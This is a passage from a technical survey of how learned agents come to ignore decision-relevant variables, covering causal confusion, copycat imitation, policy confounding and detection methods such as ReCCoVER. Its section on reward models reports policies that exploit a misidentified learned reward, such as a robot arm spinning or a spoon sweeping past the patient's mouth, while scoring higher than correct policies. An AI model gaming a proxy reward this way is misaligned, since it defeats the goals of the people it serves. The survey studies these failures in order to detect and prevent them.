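# Detecting decision-relevant variables missing from a learned agent's internal representation

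## What it means for a variable to be missing

A learned agent is a program trained with rewards for good outcomes, examples of an expert at work, or both. Examples include game-playing systems, robot controllers, and language models that plan and write code for people. Such an agent can perform well in familiar conditions even though its actions ignore something that should change them, such as a signal it saw a minute earlier or the particular object its user asked for. The fault may go unnoticed until conditions change. Researchers have built a range of tests to catch it sooner, but "missing" can refer to at least four different faults, and the meaning of a test result depends on which one is intended.

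### The T-maze

A T-shaped maze makes these faults easy to tell apart. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes one, simplified here to a single corridor. At the start, the agent sees a signal that is green or purple with equal probability. It walks down the corridor to a junction and turns towards one of two goals, one green and one purple. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other. Each step adds a reward of −0.1, so delay always lowers the total. The agent can always see its location, but it sees the signal only on the starting square.

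This maze can be described in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. The *reward* is the number the agent collects at each step. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the agent's location and which goal gives the reward. An *observation* is what the agent receives at one moment, and the *history* is all the observations and actions so far, in order. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The *representation* is the network's internal activations, or some summary of them, from which the policy computes its action. At the junction the agent no longer observes the signal, so it can reliably turn the right way only if its representation still encodes the signal's colour.

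### When a variable matters to a decision

A variable is decision-relevant if its value changes which action is best in at least some situations that the agent may meet. Decision theory has a measure for this, the value of information, which Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, trace to work by Howard in 1966. It is the rise in expected reward when the agent learns the variable $X$ before it acts, given the history $h$ that it already has:

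$$\mathrm{VoI}(X\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\mid h}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R\mid a,x,h]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[R\mid a,h]$$

We can ignore the step penalties because both goals are equally far away. An agent that has the signal at the junction earns 1 every time. An agent without it has to guess and earns ½·(+1) + ½·(−1) = 0 on average, so having the signal raises the expected reward by 1.

For a choice between two actions, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, derive an exact formula for the loss that comes from not seeing the state. Let $\delta(s)$ be the cost of the first action minus the cost of the second when the hidden state is $s$. The loss is

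$$D(h)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_h\big[|\delta(S)|\big]-\big|\mathbb{E}_h[\delta(S)]\big|\Big)$$

In the T-maze, $\delta$ is −2 after a green signal and +2 after a purple one. The first term is 2, the second is 0, and the loss is 1, as before. If nine signals in ten were green, the second term would be 1.6 and the loss only 0.2. The signal would be just as relevant on the purple runs, but an agent that ignored it would score nearly perfectly on average, so omissions can be hard to detect from average scores.

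Meng and colleagues show that the loss is zero exactly when a single action is best in every state consistent with the history. A variable can therefore predict what will happen very well and still be irrelevant to what the agent should do. For example, suppose the starting square has a lamp that is lit when the agent will receive a bonus of 0.5 in whichever goal it enters. The lamp predicts reward, but the better turn is the same whether it is lit or dark, so its value of information is zero.

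Cases like the lamp also occur in realistic planning. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In a candy-blending task, the best achievable profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the outdated glucose-syrup price in the records were still correct, and $5,110 if the outdated maltose price were. Both true prices lower the profit, but only the maltose price changes the best blend, so an agent loses nothing by not asking about the syrup price.

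A variable's relevance also depends on what other information the agent has. Tang and colleagues score each hidden fact by the worst-case loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, that even the safest plan risks without it. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride scores 0 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.141 for an agent that has every other hidden fact. The score for one vehicle's early return time instead falls from 0.353 to 0.007. In the T-maze, if an agent's route depends on the signal, its location can stand in for the colour. This stops working in a variant with ice on the floor when the agent slips onto the other route. A test result therefore holds only for the situations and background information used in the test.

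### What a representation has to keep

The strictest common standard for a representation is that it be *Markov*, meaning that it predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. With $z_t$ for the representation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $r_t$ for the reward and $h_t$ for the history, the condition is

$$\Pr(z_{t+1},r_t\mid z_t,a_t)=\Pr(z_{t+1},r_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

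*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) replaces the full history on the right-hand side with the past values of $z$ and the past actions. The difference matters if the signal never enters $z$, because neither side of the equation then contains the colour, and a representation that holds only location can satisfy it.

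A Markov representation is *minimal* if removing any variable would make it non-Markov. Suau and colleagues apply this definition to the T-maze, where the pair (initial signal, current location) is minimal. Adding the last action keeps the representation Markov but is unnecessary. Dropping the signal makes it non-Markov, because the reward at the junction then appears random.

*Aliasing* is the failure that does the damage. Two situations that call for different actions share one representation, so the policy cannot treat them differently. If $\phi$ maps histories to representations and $A^*(h)$ is the set of best actions after $h$, aliasing means

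$$\phi(h)=\phi(h')\quad\text{while}\quad A^*(h)\cap A^*(h')=\varnothing$$

Some writers use "aliased" more loosely. Allen and colleagues, for example, apply it to any states that produce the same observation, including the corridor squares, where walking on is right whatever the colour. Confusing the colours there does no immediate harm, but a network with memory builds each representation from the one before, so if it loses the colour in the corridor, it won't have it at the junction either.

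*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) gives the corresponding requirement that states with different best actions must have different representations. It also gives a stronger requirement, that two states must have different representations if any action has a different long-run value in each, and bounds the loss from violating it. If $\epsilon$ is the largest gap in action value between two states that share a representation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor that shrinks later rewards, the policy loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For a T-maze agent without the signal, $\epsilon$ is 2. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the bound is 400, while the true loss is about 1. The bound guarantees good performance when $\epsilon$ is tiny, but it is a poor estimate of how much an omission hurts performance.

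A representation that suffices for choosing the best action can keep much less than a Markov one. Li, Walsh and Littman set out a ladder of five standards in 2006, which the same researchers summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From the most demanding to the least, a representation may preserve:

- the one-step model of rewards and transitions;
- the value of every action under every policy;
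- the value of every action under the best policy;
- the best action and its value;
- the best action alone.

Under the first four criteria, the representation must keep the lamp in the T-maze, because the lamp changes the values. Only the last criterion allows the lamp to be dropped. However, planning or value learning on this coarsest representation can settle on a policy that is not optimal in the original problem, so a representation that is sufficient for a finished policy to act on may not be sufficient for training it further.

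The label "action-sufficient" can mislead here. In *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) keep a component of the state if it affects the next reward or another component that they keep. Their rule excludes the paint on the maze walls but includes the lamp. Meng and colleagues come closer to keeping only what the decision requires, in a special case with two actions where the cost is the squared distance between an object's end point and a goal $g$ in the plane. Three numbers then determine the better action for every possible goal. They are $\kappa$, the expected squared distance of the end point from the origin under the first action minus that under the second, and the two coordinates of $d$, the average end point under the first action minus that under the second. The first action is at least as good whenever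 $\kappa-2g^{\top}d\le 0$, so the agent doesn't need to reconstruct the hidden state.

A representation can fail the Markov standard without making the agent's choices worse, so evidence that a variable is missing is not by itself evidence that the agent will choose badly.

### Four ways to go missing

Four hypothetical agents all turn towards the green goal on every run. Each earns +1 after a green signal and −1 after a purple one, for an average of 0. An observer can't tell the agents apart by their turns or scores.

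The variable is *unobserved* if the agent's camera sees only in grey, because green and purple then look alike and no amount of training with that camera would help. It is *discarded* if the camera detects the colour but the network's memory overwrites it on the way down the corridor, so that nobody could recover it in usable form from the activations at the junction. It is *unused* if those activations still differ between green runs and purple runs, but the part of the network that computes the turn ignores the difference. It is *overridden* if the colour does favour the correct turn but another influence outweighs it. For example, if the signal adds 1 to the score of the matching goal and a bias left over from training adds 3 to the score of the green goal, the green goal still wins by 3 to 1 after a purple signal.

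| Case | Signal in the input | Recoverable at the junction | Shifts the scores of the goals | Decides the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | no | no | no | no |
| Discarded | yes | no | no | no |
| Unused | yes | yes | no | no |
| Overridden | yes | yes | yes | no |

Changing the signal has no effect on which way any of the four agents turns. Reading the scores behind the turn reveals the overridden signal, and trying to decode the colour from the activations distinguishes the discarded signal from the unused one. Showing the colour again at the junction might help the agent that lost it on the way, but would not help the other three. Okcu and colleagues argue that different internal failures in language-model agents can likewise produce similar behaviour yet need different explanations and interventions.

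The repairs differ just as much. The agent with the grey camera needs a new camera or someone to ask. Current language models are poor at asking. Tang and colleagues tested four of them and found that the first plan was unworkable on 58 to 98 percent of tasks when facts were missing, against 5 to 28 percent when the agent had all the facts from the start. The models' questions uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that change the best plan, only slightly more than the 32 to 41 percent they uncovered of the facts that do not.

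When an agent discards a variable, it needs to get better at retaining it, and more room does not necessarily achieve that. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (Shen and Li, 2026) studies agents that play text-based cooking games using a short plain-English note as their representation, which a language model rewrites at every step. With the full history, the agent won 97.8 percent of the validation games. With a 128-token note (roughly a hundred words) written by a prompted model, it won between 0 and 11 percent. A note with the same length limit that held the true facts won 98 to 100 percent, so the prompted model had enough space but filled it with the wrong information. Doubling the limit raised the win rate of the best prompted format to only between 22 and 40 percent.

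Fixing an unused or overridden variable requires changing how the network turns what it carries into an action, not adding a sensor or a memory. Several researchers have divided an agent's total loss along these lines. Meng and colleagues separate the loss that no policy could avoid given the observations, the loss that the representation adds, and the further loss from imperfect learning. Each of the four T-maze agents has a total loss of 1, which belongs entirely to the first category for the grey camera, entirely to the second for the overwritten memory, and roughly to the third for the other two. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTSE*, separate the loss due to what the representation omits from the loss due to poor execution given the representation, and prove that better execution cannot reduce the loss from omission. Okcu and colleagues split regret in a similar way, using beliefs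 that they decode from a model's activations.

### Named and unnamed variables

All of this is easy in the T-maze because the experimenter built it and knows that the signal is the decision-relevant variable. With a real agent, an investigator can proceed in two ways.

One approach is to name a variable in advance and test for it by changing it in the input, trying to decode it, or editing it inside the network. These tests give specific answers and can distinguish the four cases. But they require a list of candidate variables and reveal nothing about variables that are not on it. Raman and colleagues choose the most decision-relevant concepts from a bank that people or language models compiled beforehand. Tang and colleagues can compute the exact value of each hidden fact because they planted the facts.

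The alternative is to look for signs that something is missing without first naming it. Allen and colleagues compare two estimates of the reward to come, one that assumes the agent's observations are Markov and one that does not. If the estimates differ, the observations leave out something that the past contained, but the difference doesn't identify what it was. In the T-maze, the estimates would differ for an agent with no memory whether it lost the lamp or the signal, since both affect later reward. The test would not detect what the agent with the grey camera is missing. Both of its estimates would be an average of 0, because nothing it ever observes distinguishes a green run from a purple one.

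## How training leads a policy to ignore a variable

Training pushes a policy towards whatever works in the training data, so if two variables work equally well there, the policy may learn to rely on the wrong one and ignore the one it will need later. This can happen to a policy that imitates an expert, and to a model that learns people's preferences from examples. It can also happen to an agent that learns from its own experience, because its own actions can create the misleading correlation.

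### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive by *behavioural cloning*, learning to predict an expert driver's actions from what the expert saw. One network sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the network that sees it learned to brake when the light is on, whether or not there is a pedestrian ahead.

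A causal graph shows where the correlation comes from. Let $A^t$ be the expert's action at time $t$, and let $Z^t$ stand for the previous observation and the previous action together. $Z^t$ influences everything in the current observation, including the light and the pedestrian's position, but only the pedestrian influences what the expert does next:

$$\text{light}^t\leftarrow Z^t\rightarrow\text{pedestrian}^t\rightarrow A^t$$

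The brake light does not cause the expert to brake, but it is correlated with braking because it comes on when the expert brakes, and an expert who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking. De Haan and colleagues call a variable like the light a *nuisance variable* and the mistake of relying on it *causal confusion*.

The correlation holds only while the expert drives. Once the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light is on. Switching the light on by hand would not change the expert's driving, so $p(A\mid do(\text{light}))$ does not depend on the light even though $p(A\mid\text{light})$ does. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that matches the expert's response to every such intervention must have identified the true causes.

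The pedestrian is in the network's input, so the variable is observed. The network may discard this information or retain it without using it, and we can't determine which from its driving alone.

### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the fault

Developers usually check a trained network on held-out data. Here those data also come from the expert, so the light predicts braking just as well in them. A nuisance variable can even improve the held-out score, because it predicts the expert's actions well.

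De Haan and colleagues tested how seeing the previous action affects policies trained to imitate an expert. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to climb a hill, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, they added the previous action to the observation, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the control version, they replaced the extra number with random noise or left the screen unchanged. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The rewards of policies that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower held-out error but played worse.

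The paper also reproduces a 2019 comparison by Wang and colleagues of two driving networks in the near-photorealistic game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's past positions. Perplexity here measures prediction error on held-out data, so lower is better.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
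| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on all three measures. The collision counts varied a lot (the reported spreads are ±5.72 and ±2.55), so the size of the difference in collisions is uncertain. De Haan and colleagues regard the comparison as strong evidence of causal confusion. The results fit that pattern, but nobody intervened on the history to confirm that the network relied on past actions.

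An investigator often has to intervene to find the true causes of an expert's actions in a control task, because analyzing the recorded data may not identify them. De Haan and colleagues measured how many bits of information each variable in MountainCar shares with the expert's action. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Standard causal discovery algorithms also measure what each variable adds once the previous state and action, $Z^t$, are known. By that measure the true causes fell to 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the nuisance variable to 0.027, which would suggest that none of them is a cause. The values are this low because the car's motion is deterministic, as is common in control tasks, so the previous state and action determine the current state.

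### Searching for the right inputs

The remedy in the 2019 paper is a search over *masks*. A mask $G$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones, one for each input variable, and it represents a guess about which variables cause the expert's action. There are $2^n$ possible masks. Training a separate policy for each would take far too long, so de Haan and colleagues train one network to handle them all:

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

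Here $X\odot G$ multiplies each variable by its entry in the mask, which sets the hidden variables to zero. The network $f_\phi$ also receives the mask itself, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one whose true value is zero. Each training step draws a random mask and adjusts the network to predict the expert's action from the visible variables. After training, fixing a mask gives a policy that uses only the variables the mask leaves visible.

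Held-out accuracy would favour masks that include the nuisance variable, so the search needs new information. One version gets it from the reward:

1. Draw a mask with probability proportional to $\exp\langle w,G\rangle$, where $w$ holds one weight per variable. All the weights start at zero, so every mask is equally likely at first.
2. Run the policy for that mask for one episode and record the total reward.
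3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask, using all episodes so far, and use its coefficients as the new weights.
4. Repeat, and finally keep the most probable mask.

Suppose a policy in the driving example earns a reward of 10 if it sees only the pedestrian, 2 if it sees both the pedestrian and the light, and 0 otherwise. Over the four masks, seeing the pedestrian raises the average reward from 0 to 6, and seeing the light lowers it from 5 to 1. The weights are therefore +6 and −4, so the search keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

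In the other version, the search runs a mixture of the masked policies and has the expert choose an action in the situations where the policies disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. It scores each mask by how well its policy matches the expert's choices, then fits the same kind of linear model.

Both versions identified the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper. The reward version needed tens of episodes, while GAIL, another method that learns by interacting with the environment, needed about 1,500 on Hopper. In Pong, the search kept the ball and paddles and dropped the digit that showed the previous action.

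The Pong screen, compressed to 30 numbers, allows more than a billion masks, and the 50 numbers for UpNDown allow more than a quadrillion. The linear fit makes the search feasible by estimating only one weight per variable, but it assumes that each variable contributes the same amount whatever else is visible, so it can go wrong if two variables are useful only together.

The search also requires *disentangled* features, with each number describing a separate aspect of the scene. If one number mixes the pedestrian with the light, no mask can keep one and drop the other. To test this, de Haan and colleagues scrambled the three MountainCar variables into mixtures. After 20 expert queries, the reward was −165 with the mixtures and −140 with the original variables. After 30 episodes of the reward version, it was −145 with the mixtures and −137 with the original variables. Finally, expert queries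 did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

An expert to query or a reward signal may not be available. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need only to choose how each demonstration starts. They randomize the starting state and then run statistical tests on the recordings. They keep a feature if some part of the starting state is correlated with both that feature and the expert's actions soon afterwards, and mask it otherwise. They prove that this never removes a real cause under certain assumptions, including that the expert reacts only to the true state of the system and within a fixed time. The procedure can still keep a nuisance variable, and it too requires disentangled features.

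### Copying the last action

Even without seeing a brake light, a policy can often infer what the expert just did from two consecutive camera frames. It may then learn to repeat the expert's last action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose the expert in a recording waits at a red light for 50 frames and then drives for 50. A policy that always repeats the expert's last action gets every frame right except the one where the light turns green, but on the road it would never start driving. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover past actions from what it observes.

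To detect this, they train a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone, once on runs by the expert and once on runs by the imitator. If the imitator is easier to predict, it is probably repeating its own past actions. The imitator was easier to predict on all six simulated robots they tested. The prediction error for the expert was about 8 times that for the imitator on Hopper, and about 38 times on a simulated humanoid. The robots with the largest gaps also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward, and some of the simulated cheetahs never started to run.

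This test needs only recordings, and nobody has to name the missing variable beforehand. But it does not identify what the policy is ignoring. It also needs an expert for comparison, because a good policy's actions may be predictable too.

Removing the past frames to fix this would also remove information the policy needs, such as speed. Wen and colleagues found that policies with two frames did better than policies with one on five of the six robots. They therefore keep the history and train the representation to drop the surplus information about the previous action. A second network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the representation $e_t$, and the policy is penalised when the adversary succeeds. Because the previous action is also legitimately informative about the next action $a_t$, the adversary receives $a_t$ as well, so that the policy is not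 penalised for keeping information the two actions share. Formally, the training objective is to maximise the conditional entropy $H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t,a_t)$, which is the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once the representation and the next action are known.

The Hopper results show how misleading held-out accuracy can be:

| | Ordinary cloning, two frames | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
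| Error in predicting the expert's next action (×10⁻³) | 0.89 | 9.48 |
| Error in recovering the previous action (×10⁻³) | 0.38 | 5.97 |
| Reward | 293 | 683 |

The policy trained with the adversary was more than ten times worse at predicting the expert's actions than the policy trained without it, but earned more than twice the reward. Its representation held almost no information about the previous action beyond what the next action reveals, since recovering the previous action from the next action alone gives an error of 5.00. Also penalizing the total information in the representation raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

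By comparison, the mask search scored 145 on Hopper, and Wen and colleagues could not run it on the humanoid or on a four-legged robot because the observations had too many dimensions. The adversary scales better, but only because the researchers already know which nuisance variable to remove. With the adversary, the humanoid policy still scored only 671, compared with the expert's 4,963, and the method brought no significant improvement when the policy worked from images.

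### Using the expert's gaze

Newer work on images takes its information about causes from the expert's eyes. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. From the gaze points they build a map of the image that is bright where the person looked. It also includes fainter spots for where the person looked shortly before and afterwards. During training, the policy pays a penalty if the activity in its last image-processing layer differs from this map:

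$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gaze}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the 2019 test in 15 Atari games, with the previous action drawn on the screen. The gaze penalty raised scores by an average of 27.1 percent over ordinary cloning. Combining it with an earlier gaze method raised them by 32.7 percent. In the driving simulator, the improvement was 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones.

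These gains recover only part of the performance lost to causal confusion. In the game Qbert, adding the symbol cut the score of ordinary cloning from 8,646 to 3,597. The gaze penalty raised it to 5,840, a little under half of the loss. The approach also assumes that experts look only at what matters, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that distractions can draw an expert's gaze. They did not design it for the copycat problem either. A gaze map can steer a network away from a symbol in the corner of the screen, but the motion of the objects the expert is watching may also reveal past actions.

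A robot policy can learn to ignore its instructions if the scene alone is enough to predict what the demonstrator did. Causal confusion can therefore arise without an unusual extra input, such as a symbol or a dashboard light.

### Reward models that miss the point

Many systems learn their reward from people. A person compares two runs of the agent and says which is better, and a *reward model* learns to give the better run a higher score. The usual formula for the probability that the person prefers run $B$ to run $A$ is

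$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{\exp r(B)}{\exp r(A)+\exp r(B)}$$

where $r$ is the total reward that the model assigns to a run. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise $r$. If the reward model has confused a correlate with a cause, the policy will learn to ignore the real cause, however well the second stage of training works.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They computed the preferences from a known true reward, gave the reward model 52,326 comparisons, and included everything it needed in its input.

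| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies could have failed because reinforcement learning went wrong. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. The worse policy scored higher in every task. In the reaching task, a robot arm that folded up and spun quickly scored 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. Accuracy on comparisons was again a poor predictor of policy quality. In some of their experiments, reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5 percent.

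Masking irrelevant variables can't fix the kind of confusion seen in the feeding task, where the reward model used a relevant variable in the wrong way. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from in front of the patient, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth shrank along with the true distance. The reward model learned to favour a low signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. Removing irrelevant variables helped greatly in the reaching task, where the reward model had picked up on joint speed, but it did not help in feeding.

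Tien and colleagues also removed information about the food from the observations in the feeding task. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the policy itself did not need this information. But when the reward model also lacked it, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded only 4 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent when the reward model had full information. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy can therefore fail because the reward model lacked a variable that the policy itself does not need, and examining only the policy's inputs would not reveal this.

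The same fault may appear in one training run and not in another. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid worlds with misleading correlations. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return over five training runs was 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83, because some runs learned the real goal and others the false one.

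Chen and colleagues then collected comparisons for the runs that would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and arranged all the runs in a single ranking. On the lava task, this raised the average return to 17.65 and cut the standard deviation to 1.97. On a task about finding the right door, every method they tried did poorly. They describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Still, the approach makes sense because, like the expert queries in the mask search, it collects feedback on cases where the possible explanations disagree.

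### When an agent's habits hide the variable

An agent that learns by trial and error collects its own data, so its behaviour affects which correlations it sees. Suau and colleagues call the resulting problem *policy confounding*. In their full T-maze, an upper and a lower route lead to the goals. At first the agent explores many different paths, so it has to remember the signal. As it improves, it learns to go up at once after a green signal and down at once after a purple one, then take the shortest path to the matching goal.

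From then on, the agent can use its location in place of the signal and forget the colour without losing any reward. In the altered maze, after a green signal, the agent slips on ice in the middle and ends up on the lower route, where it is used to heading for the purple goal. If it always relies on its location, it earns −1 on every run, which is worse than guessing.

The rewards and the signal are unchanged, and the agent could have reached the same squares without any ice. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of *out-of-trajectory* generalisation, meaning that the agent fails on unfamiliar paths through a familiar environment. They compare it to an office robot that usually takes one corridor to fetch coffee and goes to the printer room to fetch copies. When that corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and comes back with copies.

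The definition of a Markov representation can be relaxed to describe what the agent has learned. A representation $z$ is *π-Markov* if it meets the Markov condition for histories that occur under the policy $\pi$ and for actions that $\pi$ takes:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(z_{t+1},r_t\mid z_t,a_t)=\Pr(z_{t+1},r_t\mid h_t,a_t)\quad\text{for } h_t \text{ visited under } \pi,\ \pi(a_t\mid h_t)>0$$

In the T-maze, if the agent follows the best policy, location alone satisfies this condition after the first step. It doesn't satisfy the ordinary Markov condition, which also covers paths the agent never takes. Under the agent's own policy, arriving at the green goal always gives +1, but if someone intervenes and places the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1. Suau and colleagues prove that a difference of this kind exists whenever a policy makes it possible to drop a variable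 from a minimal Markov representation.

An agent's habits can also lead it to rely on variables that have nothing to do with the task. If it always starts in the same place and takes the same steps, the time is enough to determine its position, so it can act on the time alone. Suau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which game-playing agents relied on the on-screen timer or on clouds in the background.

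To see whether real training produces these habits, they trained agents with two common algorithms. PPO learns only from data that its current policy has just collected. DQN also learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that includes actions by earlier versions of the policy. In the T-maze and two other small worlds, PPO agents at first improved in both the normal and the altered environment. Once they had settled on a route, their performance fell in the altered environment but stayed high in the normal one. DQN agents kept performing optimally in both environments long after they had found the best route.

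A further test confirmed that the PPO agents had learned to use the signal at the junction and then stopped using it. At each location in the T-maze, Suau and colleagues swapped the colour in the agent's recent observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the swap had a strong effect near the end of the upper route. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, while the effect at the starting square had grown. The network received the last ten observations, so the colour was still in its input and a lack of memory cannot explain the failure. The test does not show whether the network had discarded the colour or kept it without using it.

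DQN's advantage depends on the size of its buffer. The agent coped with the ice when the buffer could hold 100,000 experiences, but its performance on the ice declined when the buffer could hold only 10,000, because the smaller buffer soon filled with repetitions of the same few paths. Random actions can help by breaking up these repetitions. DQN with the small buffer coped with the ice when 10 percent of its actions stayed random, and so did PPO when random actions replaced 20 percent of its choices.

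Adding random actions during training failed in another of the paper's environments, Key2Door. There the agent has to pick up a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end, but it cannot see whether it has the key. Because it always passes the key first, it learns to assume that it has the key whenever it is near the door. It therefore fails in an altered version where it starts near the door without the key. The random actions probably didn't help because a few random steps seldom take the agent to the door without the key. Noise helps only if it produces the situations in which the variable matters. Too much noise can also change which policy is best, and random exploration is dangerous in some applications.

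Suau and colleagues show that an agent can stop using a variable it once relied on, and that its ordinary training score does not reveal the change. Their test worlds are small and artificial, and they do not measure how common the problem is in realistic ones.

### Turning masks into a detector

The mask search was a way to build a better imitator. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) adapts it to check an agent already trained by reinforcement learning, and drops the assumption that one mask fits every situation. In the paper's example, a medical system choosing a treatment should consider arm pain if the patient has an arm injury, but ignore it if the patient is having a heart attack.

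ReCCoVER first selects *critical states*, states that the agent values more highly than any state it can reach in one step. In practice, these tend to occur just before a large reward. ReCCoVER then trains a second policy that works with many different masks. It hides a random set of features in each training episode, much as in the 2019 method, but the policy learns from reward instead of an expert's actions.

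ReCCoVER then builds altered environments, each of which starts from a critical state and forces one feature to a chosen value. This breaks the feature's usual correlations with the others. With $N$ features and $M$ possible values for each, every critical state has $N\cdot M$ such environments, so ReCCoVER keeps only the unfamiliar ones. If the agent visited a state $n$ times in its recorded runs, the state's novelty is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1 if the agent never visited it. Gajcin and Dusparic require a novelty above 0.9, which leaves states that the agent visited at most once.

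Finally, the original agent and the masked policies each run for a few steps in every altered environment. If the original fails and some masked policy does much better, ReCCoVER reports causal confusion and recommends that policy's features. The comparison matters because a forced change can make a task impossible. If every policy fails, the original agent's failure does not show what it was relying on.

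Gajcin and Dusparic tested their method, ReCCoVER, on a simulated taxi whose passengers come with a description that usually predicts their destination. They scrambled the destination during training so that the agent would rely on the description instead. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and detected confusion in 4 of them, all at drop-off and one for each possible destination. It correctly detected none at pick-up, when the destination doesn't matter yet. In a second test, an agent had learned to follow the car in front and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER detected the fault when the light was red and the car in front drove on, which is the only case where it matters. After Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both agents to use the recommended features in the problem states, ReCCoVER detected no more confusion.

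The researchers demonstrated the method on two faults they had planted. They searched only masks that were likely to be informative, 4 of the 32 possible masks for the taxi and 3 of the 64 for the traffic task. They also inspected the flagged environments by hand to decide where each agent should use different features. It is not yet known how well the method would find a fault that nobody had planted.

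ReCCoVER also requires the agent's value estimates, a list of separate and meaningful features, a simulator that can start in any state and hold a feature fixed, and enough computing time to train the masked policies. The penalty for failure must be large enough to show up within a few steps (three for the taxi task and one for the traffic task). Because ReCCoVER checks only critical states, it can miss a bad decision made earlier.

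Whether ReCCoVER detects a fault can depend on the choice of features. In the T-maze with ice, if location is a single feature, hiding it would ruin the policy, because the agent needs it to find its way. A policy that sees both location and signal can learn the same fault as the original. In that case no masked policy does better than the original, and ReCCoVER reports nothing. If row and column are separate features, a policy without the row might still find its way using the column and the signal, and comparing it with the original could then expose the fault.

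## Changing the input and watching the action

If a variable guides an agent's action, changing the variable should change the action. An investigator can test this by changing one variable so that a different action becomes best, holding the rest of the scene fixed, and checking whether the agent switches to that action. Suau and colleagues ran a similar test when they swapped the signal's colour in the T-maze, but they measured only how much the action probabilities changed, not whether they shifted toward the new best action.

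### What each kind of change can show

Let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs that differ only in the variable of interest, and suppose that no action is best in both. A strict score is the share of such pairs in which the agent acts correctly both times:

$$S=\Pr\big[\pi(x)\in A^*(x)\ \text{and}\ \pi(x')\in A^*(x')\big]$$

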